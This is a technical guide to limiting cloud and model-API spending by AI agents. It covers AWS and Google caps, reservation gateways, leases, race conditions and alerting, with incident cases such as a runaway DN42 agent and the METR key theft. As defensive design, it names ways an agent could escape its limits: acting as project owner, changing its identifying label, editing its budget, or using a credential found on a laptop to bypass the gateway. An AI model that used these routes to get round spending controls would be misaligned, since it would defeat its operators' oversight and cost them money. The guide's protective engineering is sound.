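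A forecast-based alert can arrive before spending reaches the budget. Suppose an agent leaves machines running that cost $10 an hour, and the operator has a monthly budget of $2,000. An alert for actual spending would come after more than eight days. The machines would cost about $7,200 over a full month, so a forecast could show the problem within a day or two. At $4,000 an hour, though, the agent would use up the budget in 30 minutes, long before AWS has any data to forecast from. AWS also needs about five weeks of usage data to make forecasts, so a new account for an agent starts without them.

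### What a budget action leaves running

According to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*, a budget can automatically apply an IAM policy or an SCP, or act on chosen virtual machines and databases. The operator can require a person to approve the action first, but then spending continues until someone approves it.

A policy that denies new requests stops per-call charges, such as those for a model on Bedrock, as soon as it takes effect. But like an expired credential, it doesn't stop machines that are already running.

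Stopping the machines as well is harder, because the operator has to list them in the budget action and can't list machines that the agent hasn't launched yet. Automatic scaling also restarts the stopped machines or launches replacements, so AWS advises adding a second action that removes permissions from the role that launches the machines. Neither action stops charges for load balancers or for egress from anything still running.

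The separate account recommended earlier complicates this choice, because a budget in the management account can apply an SCP to the agent's account but can't stop machines there. To stop them, the operator needs another budget inside the agent's account and has to deny the agent permission to edit it. The SCP should block launches but allow requests to stop and delete resources, or it will interfere with cleanup.

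The denials also expire. When AWS (2020) introduced budget actions, it explained that IAM and SCP actions reset at the start of each budget period, while actions on running machines don't. If a runaway agent on a monthly budget loses its permissions on 30 September and nobody fixes or stops it, the agent gets them back on 1 October.

AWS also publishes a free add-on called Budget Controls for AWS, which emails the user at 80% of a budget and starts a workflow at 90%. It originally covered only EC2, but AWS later added Aurora databases, search clusters and some machine-learning resources. The add-on saves the operator from writing a shutdown program, but AWS Budgets still triggers it, so the delay remains.

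Faster automatic stops are only useful if the cost data is right. Shanklin (2026) reported in *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike* that a fault in July 2026 showed some AWS customers bills of billions of dollars when they had spent a few cents. iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates* attributed the fault to an update to the engine that estimates bills. Any shutdown program that acted on those estimates would have stopped accounts that had spent almost nothing.

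### AWS's new project limit

In September 2026, AWS began offering new customers a hard spending limit as part of simplified accounts called projects. Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) describes the rollout as gradual. In December, the consultancy Convective still told readers in *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit* that AWS doesn't sell a hard limit, which remains a fair description of most existing accounts.

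The owner of a project on a paid plan can set a monthly limit of $20 or more. When use reaches the limit, AWS stops all the project's resources but keeps its data. If the owner does nothing for 90 days, AWS deletes the data permanently.

The minimum can be higher than $20, because AWS won't accept a limit below its estimate of the project's likely spending. The estimate accounts for the month's spending so far, the resources already running and the previous month's use. An operator should therefore set the limit before the agent starts work. If the agent has already launched a dozen large machines, somebody has to stop them before AWS will accept a low limit.

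AWS describes the limit as "the most you'll pay per month for a project". If AWS keeps to that, it bears the cost of its own billing delay. At the DN42 rate, a project with a $20 limit could use another $2,176 of services in the eight hours before AWS noticed, and the customer would still owe $20 plus tax. But if the owner wants to restart the project that month, the new limit has to cover the spending so far and any use that AWS didn't charge for, so the owner may end up paying for the excess.

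The owner can also turn on controls that act earlier. AWS can block new resources about seven days before it expects the project to reach its limit, pause idle resources at about five days, and pause the most expensive resources at about four days. These controls suit a bill that grows slowly. An agent that spends $100 in 22 minutes passes all three points before AWS has any data on the spending.

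The definition of "idle" also misses recent mistakes, because a machine counts as idle only after 14 days in which its processor has stayed below 5% of capacity and it has sent and received less than 5 megabytes a day. The DN42 agent's five machines had no work to do while the agent waited for approval, but they would have cost about $3,600 before they could count as idle.

The control for expensive resources would catch them sooner, but it is more destructive. AWS saves copies of the most expensive machines' disks, then terminates the machines and releases their fixed addresses. On Bedrock, it deletes the capacity a customer has reserved for a model, along with any custom version the customer has trained, which the customer then has to train again.

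A project owner can raise or remove the limit immediately, so the agent must not be able to act as the owner. Operators should check this, because in Help Net Security's account of the sign-up, the owner's coding agent logs him in and sets up the tools. Operators who want to write their own service control policies (SCPs) have to turn on AWS's advanced features, and should check that the spend limit still applies afterwards.

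### Google's caps on single services

Google's spend caps are narrower. They entered public preview in July 2026 and became generally available in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four services that customers can cap: the Gemini API, which gives programs access to Google's models; the Agent Platform; and two services that run customers' code on demand. In *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps*, Aleinikov (2026) counts six, but warns that clusters, network gateways and long-term commitments can still add to the bill. Google's list doesn't include ordinary virtual machines, so a cap wouldn't have stopped a DN42 agent from renting them.

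Each cap applies to one service in one project. If an operator sets a $100 cap on each of the four services, an agent can spend $400 a month in that project, plus any overshoot. With ten such projects, the total is $4,000. An agent that can create projects could also avoid the caps entirely.

To act faster, Google uses an estimate based on list prices instead of waiting for the final cost. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, says caps on AI services take effect within minutes. Google also uses this early data to alert customers to unusual spending. The alert lists the three priced items that contribute most to the rise. Because the estimate leaves out discounts, a customer who pays 30% below list price would reach a $100 cap after spending $70.

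When spending passes the cap, Google blocks new use of the service but finishes requests already in progress and deletes nothing. Customers still pay for any spending over the cap and for resources with a fixed charge. At the start of the next month, Google lifts the block and resets the spending count to zero. An agent stuck in a loop on the last evening of the month could therefore use up two months' caps in one night.

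An operator can also lift a cap by hand, for example to let the agent finish a job. The cap then stays off for the rest of the month unless the operator also raises the amount. Someone who lifts a $100 cap to finish $5 of work may accidentally remove the only limit on the service. Moving a project to a different billing account deletes its caps, so the agent shouldn't have permission to do that either.

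### How the providers compare

Microsoft Azure's budgets worked much like AWS's in 2025. They could send alerts or trigger a program, but cost data usually took 8 to 24 hours to arrive. Azure also had a hard spending limit, but only for subscriptions that came with credit, such as free trials. Pay-as-you-go customers couldn't use it. Microsoft may have changed these terms since.

| Tool | Type | Accounts and services | Delay |
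|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Budgets alert | Alert only | All accounts and most charges | Updates 8 to 12 hours apart, from data refreshed at least daily |
| AWS budget action | Automatic action | Denies permissions, or acts on chosen machines and databases | Same as the alert |
| AWS project spend limit | Hard cap | Some new customers; covers a whole project | AWS gives no figure |
| Google Cloud budget alert | Alert only | Chosen projects and services | Actual costs usually within a day |
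| Google Cloud spend cap | Hard cap on new use | One listed service in one project | Minutes for AI services |
| Azure budget (2025) | Alert or automatic action | Most subscriptions | 8 to 24 hours for cost data |
| Azure spending limit (2025) | Hard cap | Only subscriptions with included credit | Depends on cost data |

### Caps on model calls

Google offered its first fast cap for language models. In March 2026 it let customers set a monthly spending limit on each project's use of the Gemini API. According to *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026), the cap takes effect after a delay of about 10 minutes, and customers are responsible for what they spend in that time. Mandiant's accounting agent spent about $50,000 in less than an hour. At that rate, it would have overshot such a cap by at least $8,300.

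Some customers say the caps haven't worked as promised. A post on Google's developer forum, *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, reports that spending reached €1,006.55 despite a €600 cap. A 10-minute delay would explain the extra €407 only if the project was spending about €2,440 an hour. A burst of misuse could do that, but the cap may also have taken longer than 10 minutes to take effect. *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded" despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026) describes the opposite fault, in which Google blocked a project whose recorded use was only ¥9,089. Each is one user's unconfirmed report, but an operator should test a cap with a small amount before relying on it.

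Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, counts five launches of spending limits between June and August by OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and Google. According to Baker, Anthropic and AWS limit spending per session or run of an agent, while OpenAI and Google limit it per month. With a limit of $5 per run, a runaway agent that starts 100 runs can spend $500. A monthly limit of $100 would stop it much earlier, but one bad run could use up the whole month's allowance.

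In December, AWS announced a gateway for Bedrock that checks a user's budget before a request reaches the model, according to Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*. Checking at that point avoids waiting for billing data.

### Prepaid credit and automatic top-ups

AWS's free plan works like prepaid credit, except that AWS gives the credit away. New customers get $100 when they sign up and can earn up to $100 more. The plan ends after six months or when the credit runs out, whichever comes first, and AWS then suspends the account. The customer has 90 days to upgrade before AWS erases everything in the account.

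AWS's free plan is about as safe as a cloud account gets for a first experiment with an agent, because most customers don't have to give a card number. But it is open only to people who have never had an AWS account, and it excludes services that would use up the credit immediately.

Automatic top-ups undo this kind of protection, as Albergotti, the Semafor editor, found. With them, the most a customer can lose is:

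starting credit + size of each top-up × number of top-ups allowed

With a maximum of four $5 top-ups a month, Albergotti would have paid $20 instead of almost $500. He asked OpenAI for a refund and didn't get one. The small charges may have made the problem harder to spot, since $5 on a card statement looks like an ordinary purchase.

### Should every account have a hard cap?

Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that services that charge by use should cut customers off at a set amount unless the customer removes the limit. A warning email isn't enough, he writes, because a service can run up thousands of dollars in charges while its owner is asleep. He accepts that businesses don't want their applications to fail over a budget, but guesses, without survey evidence, that most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000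 or more.

*The Sky's the Limit* (2023), an earlier article in favour of caps on AWS, proposed the opposite default. Customers would opt in to a cap, perhaps for a fixed time, so that they wouldn't accidentally leave it in place after an experiment had become a real product.

That danger is the main argument against caps. A shop that gets ten times its usual visitors runs up a much larger cloud bill, and a cap would take it offline on its busiest day. AWS calls reaching its limit "a disruptive experience" and recommends the limit mainly for experiments and test environments. Some customers don't want caps at all. When Google announced compulsory spending limits for different tiers of Gemini customers, Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps*, asked why Google couldn't just charge customers and let them pay.

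Some companies accept the interruption. By default, the web hosting company Vercel takes all of a team's live sites offline when the team reaches its spending amount, and visitors see an error. According to Vercel's *Spend Management*, raising the amount doesn't bring the sites back, and the team has to resume each one separately. A false alarm therefore causes some downtime and a few minutes of work for each site.

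A provider can meet the other objection, that a cap might destroy data, by stopping only the fast-growing charges. Bringing charges to zero would require deleting what it stores. Google blocks new use, keeps the data and continues to charge for it. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping 5,000 gigabytes costs $100 a month, which is predictable and gives the operator time to decide what to do with the data. Spending can still go slightly over the cap because storage charges continue.

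Customers were already taking greater risks without such caps. Google Cloud says many companies had built their own emergency stops, some of which cut off the account's means of payment. A cap that blocks one service is much less disruptive. The risk of data loss is therefore an objection to particular designs, such as AWS's optional control that deletes custom models, but not to caps in general.

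Critics of the providers point to the billing delay. Magnus Eriksson, a cloud architect who used to work at AWS, told InfoQ's source that a company devoted to its customers would make billing at least "semi realtime". Other suppliers have shown that billing data can be updated faster. Huawei Cloud's *How Often Is a Budget Updated?* (2024) promises hourly updates to budgets and alerts. The data company Snowflake also lets customers refresh budgets every hour, though its *Cost management* (2025) warns that this uses more computing and costs extra. At the DN42 rate, cutting the delay from 8 hours to 1 would save about $1,900, and many customers would therefore gladly pay for faster updates.

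Some critics suspect that providers are slow because they profit from overspending. Baker reports that OpenAI removed hard caps from its API earlier in 2026 and restored them in July. Baker argues that a seller can withdraw such protection whenever it suits its business. The article appeared on the site of Torii, which sells software for tracking what companies spend on applications and so has an interest in making suppliers' tools look unreliable.

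The evidence for a profit motive is mixed. Providers earn money from wasted use, and AWS has not yet offered its spend limit to existing customers. But AWS also gives up some of that money, as when it cut the DN42 bill by 71%, and Willison knows of people who avoid AWS for personal projects because they fear a runaway bill. Under the new limit, AWS would also cover the cost of its own delay in some cases, which is some evidence that the delay isn't meant to make money.

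The case for a spending cap is stronger for an agent than for an online shop. If the agent has its own account, a cap interrupts its job but leaves the company's website running, and the operator can restart an interrupted test the next morning. If the agent maintains a live service, the operator can cap the account where it builds and tests changes, and rely on alerts and a person on call for the account that customers use.

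## Reserving money before the agent acts

Provider budgets compare a limit with costs that have already built up, so a fast agent can overshoot them. An operator can avoid the billing delay by making a reservation before each action. The operator's software deducts the most the action could cost from a budget, then corrects the amount once it knows the actual cost. Hotels do something similar when they hold a deposit on a guest's card at check-in.

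### A gateway that keeps the balance

A program called a gateway should keep this account, because the agent could fail to record a purchase. The operator puts the gateway between the agent and the cloud provider. Like the program that enforces a strict rate limit, the gateway holds the cloud credential in the agent's place, and one gateway can do both jobs.

The gateway divides the budget into three amounts:

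budget = available + reserved + spent

It handles each chargeable request as follows:

1. It gives the request a unique ID and works out the most the action could cost.
2. In one indivisible operation, it checks that the available balance covers this amount and moves the amount to "reserved".
3. If the balance is too small, it refuses the request and tells the agent the price and the balance.
4. If the balance is large enough, it saves a record of the reservation and then sends the request to the provider.
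5. When the action ends, it moves the actual cost to "spent" and returns the rest to "available".

The gateway has to make the estimate in step 1, because models tended to underestimate their own costs in the BAGEN tests.

Step 2 has to be indivisible so that no other request can use the same money between the check and the deduction. An ordinary database can do both in one command:

```
UPDATE budgets
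SET available = available - 21.50, reserved = reserved + 21.50
WHERE agent = 'agent-7' AND available >= 21.50;
```

If the command changes no row, the balance was too small and the gateway refuses the request.

Requests to stop or delete resources should go through without a reservation, so an agent with an empty balance can still clean up. The gateway's identity should still have the narrow permissions and low quotas described earlier, so that a fault in the gateway can't expose the whole account.

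### Pricing a machine with a lease

A launch request has no highest cost, because the machine can run forever. The gateway can fix this by giving the machine a lease, a lifetime set at creation, after which a program removes the machine automatically. The highest cost is then:

highest cost = number of machines × price per hour × length of lease

Suppose an agent has a budget of $200 and asks for five of the DN42 agent's machines, at $2.15 an hour each. A 24-hour lease would cost $258, so the gateway refuses it. The agent then asks for two hours, which cost $21.50, and the gateway accepts. If the agent finishes after 45 minutes and terminates the machines, the balance changes like this:

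| Event | Available | Reserved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $200.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Request for 24 hours refused | $200.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Request for 2 hours accepted | $178.50 | $21.50 | $0 |
| Machines terminated after 45 minutes | $191.94 | $0 | $8.06 |

The gateway can calculate the $8.06 from the running time and the price, so it doesn't have to wait for AWS's billing data. It should still compare its figures with the bill later.

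With this budget and two-hour leases, the DN42 agent could have run nine copies of its five machines at once, for $193.50. The gateway would have refused a tenth copy, so the agent would have wasted about $200 instead of thousands.

The cleanup program should run under its own identity, as recommended earlier. It also has to delete the machine's disks and release any fixed address. A timer inside the machine is a useful backup, but an agent that controls the machine could cancel it.

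If the cleanup program runs every 15 minutes, five machines could run for up to 15 minutes past their lease, at a cost of $2.69. The gateway should include this in the reservation, bringing it to $24.19. If a deletion fails, the machines can cost more than the gateway reserved, so it should keep deducting money for them and alert the operator.

An agent that needs more time asks for a renewal, which the gateway treats as a new purchase. At $21.50 for two hours, the $200 budget covers nine leases, or 18 hours. The agent should ask well before the lease ends, so it has time to save its results if the gateway refuses. Short leases tie up less money and remove forgotten machines sooner, but an agent running a long job is more likely to forget a renewal and lose the job. An agent stuck in a loop might renew every time, so the operator may want a person to approve the third or fourth renewal.

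### Egress and whole templates

The machines can also send data to the internet, and the gateway doesn't track that traffic. Five DN42-sized machines could run up as much as $2,280 an hour in egress charges, or $4,560 during a two-hour lease that costs $21.50. The reservation therefore needs an egress allowance, and a network control has to enforce it.

The server recommended earlier can do this, because it carries all the machines' traffic and limits it to 100 megabits per second. At that speed the machines can send 90 gigabytes in two hours, which costs $8.10 at $0.09 per gigabyte. This brings the full reservation to $29.60 (ignoring the cleanup margin), so $200 covers six leases instead of nine. The server could also count the data and block traffic after a set amount, such as 20 gigabytes. The gateway would then need to reserve only $1.80 for egress, and could release whatever the machines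 didn't use.

Templates are harder to price. CloudFormation receives one request and creates the resources itself, so the gateway has to read the file, list everything in it and add up the highest costs. For a template with five machines, two load balancers and a database, a two-hour reservation might look like this:

| Item | Highest cost for two hours |
|---|---|
| Five machines at $2.15 an hour | $21.50 |
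| Two load balancers at $0.0225 an hour | $0.09, plus capacity charges |
| One database at an assumed $1 an hour | $2.00 |
| Egress at up to 100 megabits per second | $8.10 |
| Total | $31.69, plus capacity charges |

If the template includes automatic scaling, the gateway has to reserve enough money for the maximum number of machines. A group of 2 to 100 machines at $0.10 an hour each requires a $20 reservation for two hours, even if it stays at two machines and costs $0.40. Functions need a limit on the number of calls, because they have no hourly price.

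The gateway should refuse a template that contains anything it can't price. It should also refuse one that tells CloudFormation to keep resources when the stack is deleted, because these would outlast the lease. When an agent updates an existing stack, the gateway only has to reserve the increase in cost. A second copy under a new name needs a full reservation, so repeating the DN42 agent's mistake would use up the balance instead of running up an open-ended bill.

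### When no reply comes back

Suppose the gateway reserves $21.50, sends the launch request and then loses its connection. AWS may have launched all five machines or none. If the gateway times out after a minute and returns the money to the balance, the agent can spend it again while the first five machines may already be running.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how taking back an agent's allowance can break a budget. An operator allows two payments in total, and a coordinating agent gives one each to helpers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request but gets no reply, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and gives its allowance to B. B makes a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through. The agents have made three payments with permission for two, although every step looked reasonable.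 Waiting longer before taking back the allowance doesn't solve the problem, because the coordinator can't tell a request that never arrived from one whose reply is late.

The gateway should therefore keep the money reserved until it has evidence of what happened. If it labelled the machines with the request's ID when it launched them, it can search the account for that label. Finding nothing doesn't prove that the launch failed, since AWS may still be processing the request. The gateway can also resend the request with the same token, so that AWS treats it as a repeat of the first.

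If the gateway can't tell whether AWS launched the machines, Zhu and Wang's method treats the whole amount as used. This is safe but may leave some of the budget unused. If AWS did launch the machines, a lease limits the loss because the cleanup program can find them by their label and remove them on time.

The money held for calls with unconfirmed charges can exceed the confirmed charges for all the others. In the experiments in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026), the software reserved money before each model call. Of 221 calls, 215 had confirmed charges, which totaled about 12 cents. The software didn't retry the other six and kept their full reservations, which added 24 cents to the possible total.

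A gateway can also crash partway through a request, so it has to save the reservation before it sends anything. Zhang's Agent libOS, the system for long-running agents, separates three cases when it restarts. If it has no record of an action, it never sent the request. If it has a record and can confirm that it didn't send the request, it releases the reservation. If it may have sent the request, it treats the outcome as unknown, doesn't repeat the action blindly, and charges the maximum when it has no better measurement.

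The agent may also crash, start a new session and repeat its request. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes CapLease, a system that ties each allowance to one approved action and one confirmation by the user. A repeated request returns the existing allowance, even in a new session. Without such a rule, an agent could get a new budget each time it restarted.

Zhu and Wang prove that their method keeps spending within the budget if certain conditions hold. They tested it with simulated crashes and lost messages, but not in a live deployment.

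### Several helpers and one balance

Two helper agents can overspend a shared balance even if both check it first. Suppose $30 is available and each helper needs $21.50. If both read the balance at the same moment, they both see enough money and launch their machines, spending $43 in total.

Agent libOS therefore distinguishes a check from a reservation. A check rejects an action that is too expensive but sets no money aside, so another agent can spend the same amount a moment later. A reservation removes the amount from the balance, leaving only $8.50 for the second helper.

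Khan, who compiled the catalogue of overspending reports, tested this race by having three helpers each make one model call at the same time. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the software had estimated 31. One version had no protection. The others either used a lock, which lets only one helper at a time check and change the balance, or split the budget into separate shares. Khan wrote some versions in Python and others in Rust, a language that can reject a program before it runs if two parts of it try to spend the same budget.

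| Version | Budget | Calls allowed, out of 3 | Amount spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, separate shares | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, separate shares | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, lock | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The unprotected version went over budget every time, and the three protected designs never did. The 30 runs were almost identical because Khan set the model to give the same answer each time. They show that the race can happen, but not how often it does in practice. The unprotected version stayed within budget when the budget was large enough to cover all three calls.

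Some of the runs that stayed within budget are weak evidence that the limits work. With a budget of 60, the version with separate shares gave each helper 20 units, less than the estimated 31 units for a call, so it refused every call. The Rust version with a lock used a much shorter prompt that cost about 1 unit, so three calls couldn't have exceeded the budget even without a lock. The best evidence comes from the Python version with a lock and the version with separate shares and a budget of 100. Both allowed useful work and stayed within the limit.

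An operator with several helpers can give each one a separate share of the budget or let them all draw on a shared balance. Separate shares are simple, and helpers can keep working if they lose contact with each other. But if an operator splits $200 equally between ten helpers, each gets $20 and none can afford the $21.50 lease, even if the other nine are idle. A shared balance avoids this, but one busy helper can use most of it.

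Agent libOS combines a shared limit with individual ones by charging each agent's use to that agent and to every agent above it. Suppose an operator applied this method to dollars, with $200 for the main agent and $50 for each of its ten helpers. Each helper could afford two of the $21.50 leases, but all the helpers together could have only nine. The tenth request would fail because it would exceed the main agent's limit, even if the helper making it had spent nothing. Agent libOS doesn't count dollars, so the operator would have to add prices.

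An agent can exceed its share of a budget even when the budget is divided correctly. *Agent Contracts* (2026) tested a chain of three agents on 50 research topics, with a rule that their budgets couldn't add up to more than the total. The rule held in every run, but in one run an agent used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000 before the software stopped it. Zhu and Wang explain that the software checks usage between actions, so one large call can pass the limit before the next check.

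The gateway can also cause a race if the operator runs two copies of it for reliability. If the copies lose contact and both keep spending from the same balance, each can spend the last $21.50. Zhu and Wang show that the same balance can't safely remain available to both while they are out of contact. The operator has to give each copy its own share in advance or let one of them stop.

### How much to reserve

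Machines are fairly easy to price because the gateway knows the hourly rate and the length of the lease. A model call is harder to price because nobody knows beforehand how long the answer will be. Khan's software estimates the input from the size of the request, then adds the longest answer the caller allows and a safety margin.

Khan says the default estimate reserves 4 to 6 times the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls, the average was 6.2 times but the median was 2.5, so a minority of very high estimates pulled the average up. Khan calculates that if a company runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average of 50 cents, the software would reserve $3,000 a day for $500 of use. The company gets the unused money back, but can't use it for anything else in the meantime.

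High estimates also leave part of the budget unspent. In one live test, Khan gave an agent 40 tasks and a limit of 5 cents. The software allowed 22 tasks, which cost 4.04 cents in total, and refused the other 18. Each completed task cost about 0.18 cents, but the software reserved about 1 cent for it. The remaining 0.96 cents was too little for another reservation, although it would have paid for about five more tasks.

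An estimator that learns from earlier calls lowered the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the input tokens brought it close to the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. That delay hardly matters before an hour-long job, but it would slow an agent that makes thousands of short calls.

Reasoning models are a bigger problem because they produce hidden text while they work on an answer, and the provider charges for it. Khan reports that this text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and that the ordinary limit on answer length doesn't restrict it. Suppose the gateway reserves money for a 500-token answer at $15 per million tokens, which costs 0.75 cents. If the model also produces 25,000 hidden tokens, they add 37.5 cents, and the guarantee fails even if the gateway calculated the reservation correctly.

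If the provider offers a limit on reasoning tokens, the operator can add the cost of that many tokens to the reservation. At the same price, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds about 1.5 cents per call. Without such a limit, the operator can only guess how much extra to reserve.

For a single agent that makes one call at a time, the software can be very simple. Khan found that a four-line Python counter using the same estimates as the Rust library also stayed within budget in all 30 runs. Five existing tools went over budget in all 30 runs of a similar test. Three limited the number of steps instead of the cost, and two checked the cost only after each call. An operator with one agent therefore gains more from checking before the call than from using a sophisticated library. The library's advantage is preventing programming mistakes when several agents share a budget.

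### Gateways with dollar limits

Operators can already buy gateways with dollar limits for model calls. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2026) added spending limits to its AI Gateway in June, as an open beta for all customers. The gateway passes calls to model suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An operator can set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for a model, a supplier or a label such as an agent's name.

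According to Cloudflare's *Spend limits* (2026), the gateway checks the limits before it forwards a call but records the cost only after the call finishes. In Agent libOS's terms, this is a check rather than a reservation. Cloudflare warns that a burst of simultaneous calls can exceed the limit. Suppose an agent has $1 left and sends 50 calls at once, each costing $3.33, like those of Mandiant's accounting agent. If all 50 pass the check before the first one finishes, they cost about $167 in total.

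Separate budgets for each agent work only if the gateway can identify which agent is calling. In the basic version, the caller supplies a label and the gateway accepts it without checking, so an agent that changes its label can get a new budget. In June, Cloudflare was testing verified agent identities with a limited group of customers. Operators without verified identities should have their own software attach the label, so that the agent can't choose it.

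When an agent reaches its limit, the gateway normally blocks it until the next period begins. A daily limit of $100 therefore allows about $3,000 a month if nobody fixes the agent. The operator can instead have the gateway switch the agent to a cheaper model. This keeps useful work going, but a looping agent will keep spending, so the cheaper model needs a limit too.

Cloudflare describes its cost figures as estimates and applies its spending limits only to models whose prices it knows. Zuplo's *ai gateway spend ceilings and guardrails* (2026) describes a competing product that lets operators set daily or monthly limits on cost, tokens or requests for an app, a team or the whole gateway.

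These limits apply to AI traffic, so they wouldn't have stopped the DN42 agent from renting machines through AWS. An operator who wants to reserve money for machines will probably have to build a way to do it.

### What can still break the limit

A reservation works only if the gateway's figures are right. AWS may change a price, or a model supplier may report less use than it charges for. Khan simulated underreporting with 1,000 sessions. When the supplier reported half the true cost, 666 sessions went over budget, and the average overrun across all the sessions was 13.9%. When it reported a fifth, every session went over budget, by an average of 138%.

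Comparing the gateway's records with the true cost after every third call reduced the average overshoot in the second case from 138% to 23%. An operator can do this only if the supplier provides billing data quickly. AWS's billing data arrives about a day late, so the comparison would mainly help correct the next day's estimates.

The agent must also have no way around the gateway. A coding agent on an engineer's laptop might find a cloud credential in a configuration file and use it to call AWS directly. The operator should keep credentials off any computer the agent can use, and restrict the roles of the agent's machines as described earlier. Zhu and Wang's proof explicitly excludes spending through direct credentials.

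Other people can cause charges through requests that never pass through the gateway. In the earlier example of a published file, the gateway would handle one cheap upload, but the $441 of downloads would go straight from AWS's storage service to the public, bypassing the server that limits the machines' traffic. The simplest protection is to forbid the agent to publish files. If publishing is part of its job, the operator can keep the files private and deliver them through a server with its own data limit, whose full cost the gateway can reserve in advance.

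## Detecting and stopping a runaway agent, and settling the bill

Spending can get past quotas, a gateway and a budget, so an operator also needs a way to detect it. The fastest warning comes from CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. When an agent launches a machine, CloudTrail records the request and the identity that sent it, and the operator can get an alert within minutes. A cost alert arrives hours later because AWS must first measure how long the machine runs and price that time.

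InfoQ advises operators to set up alerts on RunInstances, CreateStack and InvokeModel requests before they give an agent its first credential. RunInstances launches machines, CreateStack builds everything in a template, and InvokeModel calls a language model on Bedrock. If the DN42 operator had seen such an alert 15 minutes after the first launch, the five machines would have cost about $2.70 by then.

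### Which events deserve an alert

An alert on every request would send the operator too many messages to read. The table lists four events that often come before a large bill, along with the harmless activity most likely to trigger each alert.

| Event | What it may reveal | Likely false alarm | How to reduce false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of a large machine type | An oversized plan | An approved job that needs the power | Exempt that job until a set time |
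| New stack | Repeated copies of one template | An agent that builds and deletes test stacks all day | Alert when more than, say, three stacks exist at once |
| Launch in an unused region | An agent retrying elsewhere, or a stolen key | A planned test in a new region | Add the region to the approved list before the test |
| Burst of model calls | A loop, or too many helpers | A large batch of documents to process | Compare the count with what the job should need |

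An agent can also add machines by updating an existing stack, so the stack alert should cover updates too. With this alert in place, any of the duplicate stacks in the DN42 case could have triggered a notification to the operator.

One model call can cost a hundred times as much as another, so the number of calls is only a rough guide to cost. According to HKU SPACE's *Tokenomics at scale*, Bedrock logs the model, user and number of tokens for each call, and the software company Jamf multiplies the tokens by the published prices to calculate the cost. Every 15 minutes, a program checks each user's total for the day against the usual limit, or against a temporary exception if the user has one. An agent spending $50,000 an hour, like Mandiant's accounting agent, would still spend $12,500 in 15 minutes, so a fast loop also needs a limit that applies before each call.

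AWS's anomaly detection is a slower backup because it relies on billing data. It did not cover third-party models on Bedrock, such as Anthropic's Claude, until 19 August (AWS, 2026). Its alerts break down the extra cost by service, account, region and type of use, which helps an operator find the cause.

Alerts on requests miss charges that grow without a new request, such as those for egress or for a machine that nobody removes. To catch these, the operator can run a program every hour that lists the running machines in every region, adds up their prices and checks how much data they are sending. This estimates the spend rate without billing data.

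The same hourly list helps when the billing data is wrong. In July 2026, a fault showed some AWS customers absurd bills, and AWS was still correcting its estimates hours later. TechRadar's *My soul left my body* found no reports that the cloud services had failed. An operator with the list could have checked whether anything unusual was running before shutting anything down.

Somebody also has to act on the alert, which may arrive at 3 a.m. A sensible compromise is to let a program block new launches automatically but leave deletions to a person. A false alarm then only delays a job until morning, whereas an automatic deletion could destroy the job's results.

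### Two thefts and a deliberate $1.3 million bill

Two thefts show how spending can stay hidden. In both, outsiders used a stolen but valid key, so their requests looked permitted. The operator of a runaway agent has the same problem, although neither theft involved an agent overspending on its operator's behalf.

In the smaller theft, the three-person agency lost $14,000 on Bedrock in a day. Thieves took permanent access keys from one of its machines. The keys allowed full use of Bedrock, where AWS had made every model available by default in 2025. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot designed to use Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, and expected to pay less than $100. Its normal use was so light that even a crude alert on the number of calls would have caught the theft. An alert on the use of any other model might have caught it too.

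The other victim was METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. According to METR (2026), a researcher had used a personal machine in March to host an application for running agents, and a flaw in the application silently turned off its login. An attacker got in and asked one of the agents for its key. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of model credit, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

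This averages $28,600 a day, twice the agency's loss, but nobody noticed for weeks. METR often ran large evaluations, so its staff were used to heavy use and to rate-limit errors, many of which meant nothing. Not all users could see rate-limited requests on its usage dashboard. The credit was free, so there was no growing bill for anyone to notice. METR also couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. It has since added spend alerts where it can and removed alerts that were only noise.

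An alert based on size alone would also have flagged work that somebody wanted. Peter Steinberger's team, for example, deliberately spent $1.3 million in a month, or about $43,500 a day, on work on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Its agents reviewed code, looked for security faults and wrote fixes. Tom's Hardware reports OpenAI's estimate that Codex costs an average of $100 to $200 per developer per month, so the three-person team spent more than 2,000 times that per member.

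Going by these averages, a threshold of $40,000 a day would have flagged Steinberger's work and missed the theft from METR. METR recognised the theft when it realised the extra use was not part of an evaluation. An operator can make the same check routine by keeping a list of approved jobs, each with an expected hourly cost, a maximum total and an end time. Spending of $5 an hour that matches no job on the list then deserves more attention than planned spending of $1,000 an hour.

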